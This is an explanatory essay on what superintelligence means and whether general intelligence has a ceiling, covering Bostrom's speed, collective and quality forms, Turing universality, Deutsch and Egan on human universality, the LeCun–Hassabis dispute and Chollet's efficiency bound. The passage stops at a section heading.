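# The meaning of superintelligence: a ceiling on general intelligence, or gains from speed, memory and tools

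## What superintelligence means and what the word leaves open

Superintelligence, abbreviated ASI when the intellect is artificial, means an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Writers mostly use the term when discussing AI, for the stage beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human breadth and level of ability. The definition doesn't specify how such an intellect would outperform people. It might think in ways that no human could follow even with unlimited time, or it might think much as people do, but faster, with a larger memory and in many copies at once. Writers use the same word for both possibilities, which causes some of the disagreement about how far machines can go.

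The modern idea of superintelligence goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

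Good did not say how an ultraintelligent machine's thinking would surpass people's, but his asides suggest a difference more of quantity than of kind. He thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human attainments, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He credited machines with the advantage in speed and accuracy and people with the advantage in imagination, but he qualified the latter by arguing that a large part of imagination in chess reduces to routine, since ideas that require imagination from an amateur are routine for a master. If the same is true outside chess, some of what looks like a better kind of thinking is a larger stock of practised routines.

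Most writers now start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which applies the word to any kind of mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all the domains that matter (quoted in Trazzi and Yampolskiy, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, 2018). *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) instead follows Good, requiring the machine to be far above every human in every intellectual domain. Bostrom's "virtually all" is weaker than Good's "all" because it allows exceptions. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates this with an imaginary system that beats humans in 17 domains out of 20, and contrasts it with a "savant", such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold, which beats them in one or a few.

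Later definitions also disagree about which humans the machine has to beat. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) was stricter on this point than Bostrom's 2014 definition, requiring an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects; nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example.

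### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Both definitions concern results. Bostrom's book also sorts superintelligences by how they get the results, into three forms.

A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom*, is an emulation (a working copy of a brain in software) that runs at ten thousand times the speed of the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is about right, since four hours at that speed equal 40,000 hours of thought, or more than four and a half years without sleep.

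A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Adding members or organising them better makes it more capable, and it does best on work that can be split into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, gives an example of a task it does badly. One person working at ten times the normal speed will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one person at normal speed.

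A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom explains this by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals, or between people who have some mental faculty and people who lack it. Only this form involves the stronger claim that there is intellectual work humans in practice cannot do at all. It is also the hardest to define. "Ten times as fast" and "ten times as many" have plain meanings, but *Superintelligence 5* points out that it is not obvious what multiplying the quality of a mind by ten would involve.

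The word "qualitative" has a second use that is easily confused with this one. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay that predates the book of the same name, lists better architectures and better learning algorithms as "qualitative" advantages a machine might have, and suggests they may matter more than processing power and memory. But a machine with a better learning algorithm could reach the same understanding as humans from fewer examples. It would then think in a better way than humans do without having any ideas beyond human reach.

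Bostrom then distinguishes each form's direct reach from its indirect reach. Direct reach covers the tasks a system handles well as it stands, such as long chains of reasoning for a fast mind or divisible projects for a collective. Indirect reach covers what it could achieve by first building something else. A fast mind could spend what feels to it like centuries designing a better mind. A large, well-run collective could do the same research in parallel, and a quality superintelligence could design faster hardware or copy itself. Since each form can lead to the others, Bostrom concludes that their indirect reach is the same.

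The conclusion holds only if the builders have the time and resources to finish the job and a qualitatively better mind is possible. They would not necessarily have to understand what they build, since blind evolution produced human intelligence. But if indirect reach counts, humans already have it too, because they could do whatever a superintelligence does by building one and handing it the task. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note this in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, and exclude this indirect route as against the spirit of the term.

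### Machines that can run one another's programs

One of the main arguments for a ceiling on general intelligence borrows from the theory of computation. In 1936 Turing described a simple imaginary machine. It has a paper tape, as long as it needs, divided into squares; a head that reads one square at a time; and a fixed table of rules. Based on the machine's current state and the symbol it reads, a rule determines which symbol it writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. With the right table, a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a modern computer program can.

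Turing also showed that a machine with a single fixed table can do what any other Turing machine does. This universal machine reads a description of the other machine and its input from the tape, then works out step by step what that machine would have done. A system that can do this is Turing-complete, meaning that with enough time and memory it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Ordinary computers are Turing-complete if we ignore the limits of their memory. *Computing machinery and intelligence* (Turing, 1950) makes the same point about digital computers, which can mimic any other machine that moves in steps between definite states.

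Suppose a fast computer performs a billion steps a second and finishes a calculation in one second. An old computer performs a thousand steps a second, and because its circuits are different, it needs ten steps to imitate one of the fast computer's. It therefore needs ten billion steps, which take ten million seconds, or nearly four months. If the calculation needs more memory than the old computer has, someone will have to keep adding disks. At the end, it prints the same answer. A clerk with pencil, paper and the list of rules could also produce that answer, though at one step a second even the original billion steps would take almost 32 years.

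So all Turing-complete machines can compute the same things, and differ only in the time and memory they use. None of them can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem), and Genewein and colleagues count this among the limits that would apply to a superintelligence as much as to anyone else. Extending the result to minds takes further steps. One is that a computer could simulate everything a brain does. Most researchers accept this, though the physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may depend on physics no computer can reproduce. The harder step is from following a program to understanding. The clerk has followed the program, but it is not clear that the clerk has understood anything, and much of the dispute over whether human minds are universal is about that difference.

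### Working memory

Working memory is what psychologists call the capacity to hold items in mind and relate them to one another, and a person can manage only a few at a time. To multiply 47 by 86 mentally, one can work out that forty 86s make 3,440, remember that number while working out that seven 86s make 602, and then add the two to get 4,042. Each step is easy, but most people still find the calculation a strain. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's survey of human limits gives the psychologist George Miller's classic figure of seven items, plus or minus two, while Bostrom's book gives four or five. A single item can contain a lot of information. Someone who knows a little history can remember 10661945 as two dates, 1066 and 1945, while someone else has to remember eight digits.

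Writing things down helps people store information, but it helps less with relating it, because a reader can still bring together only a few pieces at a time. Machines face no such fixed limit. Genewein and colleagues expect machines to have dramatically larger working memories than humans, and language models already take in several books in seconds. On its face, this advantage is quantitative, meaning the same kind of thinking with more speed, memory, copies or reliability. But an argument with forty interlocking parts may not break down into steps small enough for a person to handle. People who think machines could have thoughts closed to humans often have something like this in mind.

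### Three limits that go by the name of "ceiling"

"Intelligence has a ceiling" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

A ceiling on general intelligence can mean a limit on what a mind can understand. The range ceiling is the claim that all general minds past some threshold can understand the same things, given enough time and memory. A dog is below the threshold and will never follow a proof, however long it has. Two minds above the threshold might differ enormously in how quickly they follow the proof, but neither could have an idea that the other could never understand. The physicist David Deutsch and the novelist Greg Egan both hold that humans are above the threshold.

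The efficiency ceiling is the claim that there is a maximum rate at which any mind can turn experience into skill. The AI researcher François Chollet argues for it. The game of twenty questions illustrates the idea. If someone has picked one object out of a million, all equally likely, and answers only yes or no, then ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities and twenty can distinguish 1,048,576. A perfect player needs twenty questions and a poor player needs more, but even a genius can't reliably succeed with ten, because ten answers don't provide enough information.

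Performance at a single task can also have a limit. In noughts and crosses every position has a best move, and two players who know those moves will always draw. *What is Vinge's principle?*, an explainer from AISafety.info, uses the word "ceiling" for this limit, which lets a child who has learned the game draw with a superintelligent computer. A ceiling in such a simple game is poor evidence of one in a richer domain. *rich domain*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, ranks domains by how far they exceed our ability to search through all the good strategies. Noughts and crosses as pure logic is at the bottom, followed by chess and then Go. Noughts and crosses in the real world ranks above all of these, presumably because a human opponent can lose concentration or take a bribe, and the real world as a whole is at the top.

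### Where humans might stand

There are three broad positions on both range and efficiency: there is a ceiling and humans are at or near it, there is a ceiling far above humans, or there is no ceiling. Someone can hold different positions on the two. For example, they could think that humans can understand anything that can be understood, but learn far more slowly than is possible.

Genewein and colleagues clearly hold the middle position. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems are counted. They also describe an upper limit, Universal AI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns from its data as efficiently as any agent can, averaged over all computable environments. No computer can run it, so real machines could only approach it. Bostrom also sees no reason to suppose that humans are at the limit of what a biological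 brain can do. He thinks we are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation, and filled that niche because we got there first. This is a good argument against human efficiency being the best possible. It is a much weaker argument against the range ceiling, because humans could be past the threshold even if they only just crossed it.

The view that there is no ceiling is easier to hold about range than about efficiency. For range, it would mean an endless series of minds, each able to grasp things that the ones before it could not. For efficiency, cases like the million objects make the view hard to hold literally. Physics also limits any actual machine: signals travel no faster than light, erasing information takes energy, and a finite space with finite energy can contain only so much information. In practice, "no ceiling" usually means that no one will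 reach the ceiling before running out of money, energy or room.

All of these positions are compatible with very large quantitative advantages. On the one least favourable to machines, humans have reached both ceilings. A machine would still need its twenty questions to find the object, but it could ask them in a fraction of a second, if the answers came back quickly enough, and play a million such games at once. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite Bostrom's comparison of neurons, which peak at about 200 cycles a second, with processors that run at around two billion. They add that this overstates the gap, since the brain does far more of its work in parallel. A small part of that gap would still leave room for Bostrom's speed superintelligence, even if no mind could have a wider range than ours.

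## The argument that human minds are already universal

The claim that no mind could have a wider range than ours has a short argument behind it, which begins with Turing's result about machines and ends with a conclusion about people:

1. A human brain is Turing-complete, so with enough time and memory it can run any program.
2. Every mind, whether human, alien or artificial, is a program running on some physical machine.
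3. A human could therefore do any thinking that another mind does, and could fall short only in speed and memory.
4. People can add speed and memory, with notebooks and computers now and perhaps with additions to the brain later.

If all of this is right, a superintelligence could have many thoughts we haven't had, but none that we couldn't have. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) gives this as the reason some experts treat human-level intelligence as special rather than as one more point on a scale that starts with worms. They rely on the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a person following rules can compute a function on whole numbers if and only if some Turing machine can, given unlimited resources for both. Yampolskiy adds that researchers still disagree about whether anyone could prove the thesis.

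### Egan's notebook and Deutsch's universal explainers

In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), Egan compares his 1988 Amiga 500 with his 2008 iMac. The Amiga could do anything the iMac can, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. Egan suspects that something similar is true of minds. Aliens with a billion-year head start on us might think faster and know many more facts, but they would think with the same basic set of general-purpose tools. They would have plenty to tell us, and "given enough patience, and a very large notebook" we could understand it.

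Egan only suspects that what holds for computers also holds for minds, and he bases this on an analogy. The exception for real time also covers more tasks than it seems to. It includes driving in traffic and playing chess against a clock, where the right answer doesn't help if it comes too late.

David Deutsch reaches the same conclusion with a longer argument. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he describes people as universal explainers, meaning they can explain anything that can be explained. He also counts any aliens or AGIs with the same ability as people. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay on his ideas, quotes him as writing that "there can be only one type of person".

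Deutsch expects an explanation to do more than predict correctly. According to *Book Review*, a summary of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, a good explanation accounts for what people observe and is hard to vary. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Persephone has gone down to the underworld. This explanation is easy to vary, because a storyteller could replace her with another god and still explain winter. The explanation that seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis is hard to vary, because a different tilt would mean different seasons. It also implies that Australia has its summer during the Greek winter, which nobody could have worked out from the myth.

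Deutsch thinks the ability to explain things becomes universal in a jump, as happened with writing. A script with one picture for each word needs a new picture for every new word, so however many pictures scribes add, there will be words they can't write. An alphabet of two or three dozen letters can spell every word in the language, including words nobody has coined yet. Adding letters might make spelling more convenient, but it wouldn't let people write any more words.

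In a 2022 interview titled *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. On hardware, Deutsch gave roughly the numbered argument above and added that people can make up any shortfall in speed or memory by using the same technology that a faster mind runs on. On software, he claimed that there are no concepts humans are inherently incapable of understanding.

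The hardware half of the argument is weaker than it seems, because a laptop is also Turing-complete and doesn't understand anything merely because of that. A reader who commented on *Interview with Greg Egan* objected that earthworms have neurons and sensors too, so by the same argument they should be able to understand us. Deutsch accepts something close to this. He told Patel that an ape could in principle have a fully human intellect if someone transferred the program from a human mind by intricately changing the ape's neurons. In his view, then, apes mainly lack the right program. The case for human universality therefore depends on whether our own program can reach every explanation, and Turing's theorem has no bearing on that.

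History gives Deutsch some support. Deutsch (2019) writes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that for most of our species' existence our ancestors were barely people, and that this was not because of any inadequacy in their brains. Anatomically modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years and writing for about 5,000, so people with brains much like ours lived for a very long time without algebra or physics. This is decent evidence that what people have achieved so far is a poor guide to what their brains allow, but it doesn't show whether there is a limit further on.

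### A finite brain and an unlimited notebook

Strictly speaking, no brain is Turing-complete, because every brain has a finite number of neurons and so a finite memory. Suppose someone reads out a long string of opening and closing brackets, and a listener has to say at the end whether they match. The listener must keep track of how many brackets are open. A device with ten bits of memory has only 1,024 possible states, so it can count from 0 to 1,023 and will fail on a string that opens 1,024 brackets before closing any. More memory raises this limit but doesn't remove it. With pencil and paper, the listener can keep counting until the paper runs out.

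The argument therefore depends on Egan's notebook. Turing modelled his machine on a clerk doing sums on paper. The person corresponds to the machine's head and table of rules, and the notebook corresponds to its tape. The person and the notebook are universal only together. A clerk who makes one mistake every million steps would make about a thousand in a calculation of a billion steps, although two clerks who compared their pages could catch most of them.

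A harder problem is that people can't reprogram themselves as freely as they can reprogram a computer. A person can follow almost any list of simple instructions one at a time, which is enough for universality in Turing's sense, but nobody can rewrite at will the parts of the brain that recognise faces or parse sentences. Some of this machinery may be innate. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children are born with a structure that shapes every language they can naturally learn, and Kant argued that the mind imposes space, time and causation on whatever it perceives. If so, humans are universal when they think slowly and deliberately, but much of their fast processing is fixed. How much this matters depends largely on how far understanding relies on the fast processing.

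Deutsch's premise that every mind is a program rests on the principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including brains. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny that brains work by computing. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs their argument as follows. The world contains complex systems that no computer can model accurately enough to be useful, partly because tiny initial differences grow into large ones. People still cope with such systems. If brains were computers, people could cope only by modelling the systems accurately. So brains are not computers. Landgrebe and Smith think that people cope by coupling with the systems around them, in a continuous interaction that no computer could reproduce.

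Simon defends the computational view, and the premise about coping looks weak. A helmsman can't predict the waves an hour ahead, but only needs to respond to each one as it comes. An autopilot, which is a computer, steers the same way. Landgrebe and Smith also doubt that anyone could emulate a brain, since the brain is a complex system of this kind. That may make it impossible to forecast exactly what a particular person will think next Tuesday, but an emulation might still think as well as that person does, just as a weather model can produce realistic storms without getting the date of any real storm right. If Landgrebe and Smith were right, the argument for a ceiling would lose a premise, but the case for expecting computers to outthink people would weaken at least as much.

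### Executing a program and understanding it

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting alone in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle looks up the shapes, copies out the characters the rules prescribe and passes back the answers. The people outside take the answers for a native speaker's, but Searle doesn't understand any Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

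The Chinese room is a problem for Egan even if Searle's own conclusion is wrong. Suppose only an alien mind can grasp the aliens' best idea. A very patient human could work through such a mind's program in notebooks, one step at a time, for billions of years, but would end up understanding the idea no better than Searle understood Chinese. The usual reply to Searle is that the whole system of person, rulebook and paper understands Chinese even though the person doesn't. That may be so, but it doesn't support Egan's claim that we would understand the idea, because the system that understood it would be an alien mind with a human for a processor.

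Schoolchildren can also execute a procedure without understanding it. A bright seven-year-old can learn by rote to differentiate powers of x by putting the power in front and reducing it by one, so that x³ becomes 3x². She can get the right answers without knowing that they relate to the slope of a curve, and if she forgets the rule she can't work it out again. At seventeen she may understand it perfectly well. To get there she needed to learn how the rule relates to graphs and rates of change, which ten years of repeating it wouldn't have taught her.

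Egan's argument doesn't have to rely on emulation. His aliens tell us things, and presumably we can take notes and ask questions. On this reading, he claims that every explanation breaks down into steps small enough for a human to understand, and that a human who has learned the steps can put them together. Mathematicians do this with proofs that run to hundreds of pages, checking each intermediate result once and then treating it as a single item. Another reader of *Interview with Greg Egan* doubted that this always works, because grasping complex relationships takes enough working memory. Turing's theorem is only about following the steps, so it can't settle whether a human could understand what they add up to.

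### Why people learn such different amounts

Many people have trouble with simple forms, which seems to count against the claim that all people are universal explainers. Patel raised this objection with Deutsch, citing the National Adult Literacy Survey. According to Patel, 21 to 24% of Americans were at the survey's lowest level, unable to do such things as find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing.

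Deutsch answered that in principle they could. Some people have brain damage that rules it out, but he thinks a quarter of the population is far too many for faulty hardware to be the cause. He concludes that the cause is software, which for him includes everything that people have learned and everything they want. Brett Hall, who popularises Deutsch's ideas, has often said that he would like to speak Mandarin. Deutsch said Hall never will, because he will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's own relatives, who had to migrate a couple of generations ago, quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. He compares people who can't read a driving licence to people from another culture. Someone who thinks in terms of pride and fear rather than logic would have to learn much more than vocabulary before quantum computing made sense.

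Patel replied that identical twins who grow up in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, roughly what one would expect if the same person took the test on two different days, and that skull size correlates with IQ at about 0.3. (A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation in scores.) Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere and that twin studies control for only a few of the things that might matter. He suggested that IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child at around the age of four, and that adults might unknowingly respond to some trait that identical twins share. Patel objected that researchers have never found such a trait, even though parents in different families would all have to be reacting to it reliably. Deutsch said that the trait needn't be obvious, since parents process a huge amount of information about their children without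 being aware of most of it.

Patel has the stronger argument here. Deutsch's hidden trait is possible, but it is easy to vary, because he could suggest another candidate if a study ruled one out. By his own standard, that makes it a bad explanation. Still, Deutsch could concede the point and keep the range ceiling, which allows people to differ by any amount in how fast they learn, for genetic or other reasons.

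However, differences in speed can matter as much as differences in range. Someone who would need 300 years of study to understand quantum computing can understand it in principle but never will. A reader of *Interview with Greg Egan* similarly says that being able to follow all of the physicist Edward Witten's thoughts in unlimited time is not worth much to somebody whose time is short. The same reader mentions two chess programs that run on the same hardware, one rated about 400 points above the other. The stronger program should score about ten points in every eleven games, although the computer is equally universal in both cases.

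### Concepts that might be closed to us

Some writers think there are ideas we could never understand, however long we studied. According to Deutsch, the astronomer Martin Rees believes that extraterrestrials might comprehend something beyond quantum mechanics that we can't, just as we comprehend quantum mechanics and apes can't. On this view, extra memory wouldn't help us, because our brains, unlike the aliens', would lack the right structure for these concepts.

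The philosopher Colin McGinn calls this cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a property if none of its ways of forming concepts can lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot. McGinn's main example of a property that people cannot grasp is the one that links the brain to consciousness. He thinks it is a natural property of the brain, but that we have only two ways of looking for it and neither can find it. Introspection shows us our experiences but not the brain, and observing the brain never shows us an experience. A mind of another design might find the answer obvious.

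In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch replies to Rees that if we lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we lack something else, then in his view Rees is in effect appealing to the supernatural, because one could say of anything that its explanation is beyond us. Deutsch also told Patel that whatever part of an alien brain produces the special insight is a physical object that receives and sends signals. An artificial device could compute the same signals, and surgeons could connect it to a human brain. He says the same about love. Someone born without the part of the brain that love requires could have such a device fitted, and would then be able to feel it.

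This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that no addition to our brains could help. But it implies that the person couldn't understand the concept without the device. The argument also applies equally to apes, which by Deutsch's account could understand quantum mechanics after the right changes to their neurons. Either such additions count, in which case apes are universal too and universality no longer separates us from them, or they don't count and the device can't show that we are universal.

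Deutsch can still say that humans create explanations and apes don't. Patel challenged this with the example of a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps at a door handle, never having seen another cat do it. The cat appears to have made a guess and tried it out. If creativity can exist in a bounded form, Patel argued, human creativity might be bounded too. Deutsch denied that the cat is creative. He said a wolf can run through a pattern of trees it has never seen before because its genes contain a very sophisticated program for dealing with trees. A cat's program for jumping onto branches could also work on door handles. Telling a scary story round a campfire takes much less sophisticated programming, he said, but no animal does it.

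This disagreement matters because the range ceiling requires a threshold. If creativity comes in degrees, the alphabet is a poor comparison, and it would be a coincidence if humans had the largest possible amount. Yampolskiy sees less of a threshold than Deutsch does. He suggests that a dog might learn to play decent chess with thousands of years of training, since its neural network is very similar to ours, though he admits that this is speculation until someone can test it on a simulated dog.

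One argument for Egan's conclusion does not rely on computers. The philosopher Donald Davidson, whom another of Egan's readers mentions, attacked the idea that different minds might have entirely different conceptual schemes. He argued that we can recognise something as a language only by translating it. If we could not translate any of the noises aliens made, we would have no reason to think they were talking. This is an argument against the possibility of completely alien minds. It seems less effective against the possibility of aliens whose speech we can translate except on a few subjects that we never manage to understand.

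When Patel asked what could falsify the view that all interesting problems are soluble, Deutsch replied that it is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could prove wrong. He argues that a claim of impossibility needs a reason. Mathematicians have such a reason, because they can prove that almost all mathematical propositions are undecidable. He thinks even this limits prediction more than understanding. If the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write it down as f(x) and study its properties. Nobody has a comparable proof that some truth about the world is beyond human understanding.

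Deutsch is right to ask for reasons when someone wants to give up on a problem. But whether minds with a wider range than ours are possible is a separate question, and the lack of a proof leaves the probability well above zero. We can't give a clear example of a concept we are unable to form, but this isn't surprising, since an ape couldn't give an example of a concept beyond apes.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether humans are general

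In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI disagreed publicly about whether human intelligence is general. The dispute began with The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast episode of 15 December with Turing Award winner Yann LeCun. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun denied that general intelligence exists. He said people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only appears general. Humans are terrible at chess, for example, because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves. He also said that robots still can't do what a cat can.

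Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis calls a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He counts human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines of this kind.

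Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem that all learning methods perform equally well on average across every possible problem. For example, if all strings of zeros and ones are equally likely, the next digit is equally likely to be a zero or a one whatever came before, so every rule for guessing it is right half the time. A learner can do better only if some patterns are more common than others and it favours those patterns. He also granted that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen may not play optimally, because Carlsen has finite memory and limited time for each move. But Hassabis was impressed that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, and build 747s.

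LeCun also supports his view by comparing the number of possible visual tasks with the number of possible brains. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Suppose that each is either on or off, and that a visual task consists of answering yes or no to every possible pattern. Two fibres would give four patterns and 16 possible tasks, because there are 16 ways to assign a yes or no to each pattern. Five fibres would give 32 patterns and more than four billion tasks. For a million fibres, the number of patterns has about 301,000 digits, and the number of tasks is two raised to the power of the number of patterns. Suppose also that a brain has a hundred trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) and that 32 bits are enough to describe each one. Describing the whole brain then takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so there are at most two to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ different brains, and together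 they can perform at most that many visual tasks, which is practically none of the possible ones.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion applies to every machine. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A computer that stored one bit in each of them could be in two to the power of 10⁸⁰ states, which is still tiny compared with the number of tasks. So the count gives no reason to expect that an AI could be general where humans are not. Nearly all of the tasks are also arbitrary lists of yeses and noes without any pattern. The shortest way to describe such a list is to write it out in full, so there is nothing in it to understand, and a mind loses little by being unable to perform the task.

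A task with a simple pattern shows more clearly where LeCun and Hassabis differ. One such task is to say whether a picture made up of a million black and white dots has an odd number of black dots. Nobody can see the answer at a glance, but anyone who can count can find it with a pencil in less than twelve days, at one dot a second. LeCun is talking about what a brain can do with the wiring and time it actually has, while Hassabis is talking about what it could eventually do with a suitable method.

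LeCun and three co-authors develop his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They discuss two reasons for calling humans general: an ordinary educated person can do many different kinds of things, and people can train for any task, from medicine to plumbing. They consider both circular, because people who give these reasons define generality by what humans do and then find that humans have it. They argue that evolution made us good at what mattered for survival, so walking seems easy to us and chess hard, although chess proved much easier to program. Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. Many animals also do things that humans can't do well, such as finding their way by echoes.

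The paper responds to Hassabis and Musk that it is far from obvious that brains are even approximately Turing-complete. Even if they were, it would make little difference, because people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots. The paper therefore proposes replacing the goal of AGI with that of building systems that quickly learn useful tasks, including tasks beyond human ability.

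The charge of circularity is fair against many definitions of AGI, but not against Hassabis's standard, which is anything computable and makes no reference to humans. The examples from Goldfeder and colleagues are also much weaker evidence about what humans can understand than about what they do well, and the range ceiling is about understanding. Few people can find their way by echoes, but people worked out how bats do it and built sonar. Nobody can match a chess program at the board, but programmers understand how it searches, and with enough paper a person could work through the search by hand. The examples do show that humans perform well at only a small part of what is possible, but Hassabis had more or less granted that already.

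Deutsch agrees with Hassabis about humans but uses a different test of generality. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he holds that human thinking is mostly choosing motivations, and that we know people are general intelligences because we can tell the story of how they chose. On this view, AGI can't be tested for in the way ordinary software is tested, and being an approximate Turing machine is not enough. He did accept a test suggested by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Deutsch would be convinced if a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it.

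### The same answer at a different price

A person with unlimited paper and time can carry out any computation that a computer can. None of the objections refute this part of the argument, and it applies to every AI that runs on a computer. Whether the same person could also come to understand everything that such an AI understands is an open question. The history of science gives some reason to think so, but there is no proof either way. Even if people could, there would be no limit on how long it might take them.

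When Deutsch explained to Patel what he meant by running "any" program, he set aside the many travelling salesman problems that nobody could solve within the age of the universe. The task in these problems is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Thirty cities allow about 4.4 × 10³⁰ trips, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about ten thousand times the age of the universe. A method from 1962 finds the best routes through small groups of cities first and uses them to build the best routes through larger groups. For thirty cities it takes about a trillion steps, which the same computer could finish in roughly a quarter of an hour. A universal machine can run either program, and both give the same answer.

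## The argument that intelligence has a best possible efficiency

The 1962 method for planning round trips saves steps. A learner can also save experience by getting more skill out of the same lessons, and François Chollet sees an upper limit to this kind of efficiency. Suppose two people who have never seen a chessboard take the same fifty lessons, and afterwards one beats the other every time. They started out knowing equally little, so the winner made better use of the lessons. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, taking account of what it knew at the start (its priors), how much experience it had, and how far the tasks went beyond that experience.

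Chollet wanted a definition that would not confuse intelligence with skill, because developers can make a program skilled at a task by building in the answers or giving it unlimited practice. His extreme case is a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. It could play very well and still be useless at any other game. A real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. That is 1,800 times as much practice as a 25-year-old champion would have had by playing without a break since birth. Once the public could play against the system, some players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

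### Skill for each bit of experience

Chollet's formula gives each task a score, which is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and averages the scores over all the tasks, with more weight on the ones people value more. The last three quantities are all relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long. If the learner's built-in knowledge already supplies 200 of them, its priors are 0.2. Experience is the relevant information in each lesson that is new to the learner, so a learner who misses the point of a lesson and has to repeat it must count it twice. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the program that somebody would still have to find, given the learner's initial knowledge and the simplest program that fits the training examples. Say that this is 0.5.

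A learner that absorbs everything immediately needs to see the missing 800 bits only once. Its experience is 0.8, and with skill set at 1 it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. A slower learner that works through 3,800 bits to reach the same skill scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 3.8) = 0.125, a quarter of the first learner's score.

The example also suggests why there should be a limit. If the program is 1,000 bits long and the learner starts with 200, it has to get the other 800 from somewhere else. It may need fewer if it makes a lucky guess or finds a different program that also works, but it can't count on either.

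In March 2026 Chollet drew a broader conclusion in a series of posts on X, which the blog Noahpinion quotes. He wrote that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and that people wrongly imagine it as an unlimited quantity like height, so that a future AI might have an IQ of 10,000. He compared increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, because once the ball is nearly spherical, any improvement is marginal. He added that smart individuals "aren't quite at the optimal bound yet", which implies that they are not far off. He also wrote that people can get most of the machines' other advantages from tools.

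Chollet makes two claims, that there is a bound and that people are near it, and the second doesn't follow from the first. A heat engine that runs between 600 and 300 kelvin can convert at most half of its heat into work. An engine that converts only 5% has the same bound as one that converts 45%, but is much further from it.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) proposes a ratio with no upper bound. It divides the base-2 logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the system's description. A printed multiplication table needs another entry for every product it covers, so its ratio falls as the table grows. A multiplication program stays the same length while it handles longer and longer numbers, so its ratio rises without limit. By this measure, a single logic gate can score higher than a human brain in a fixed domain, because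 the gate's description takes only four bits. That makes Choi's ratio look more like a measure of compactness than of intelligence. Still, the comparison shows that Chollet's bound depends on his choice of what to count, because a learner can extract only so much information from a set of data, while a short rule can have endlessly many consequences.

### The highest score any agent could get

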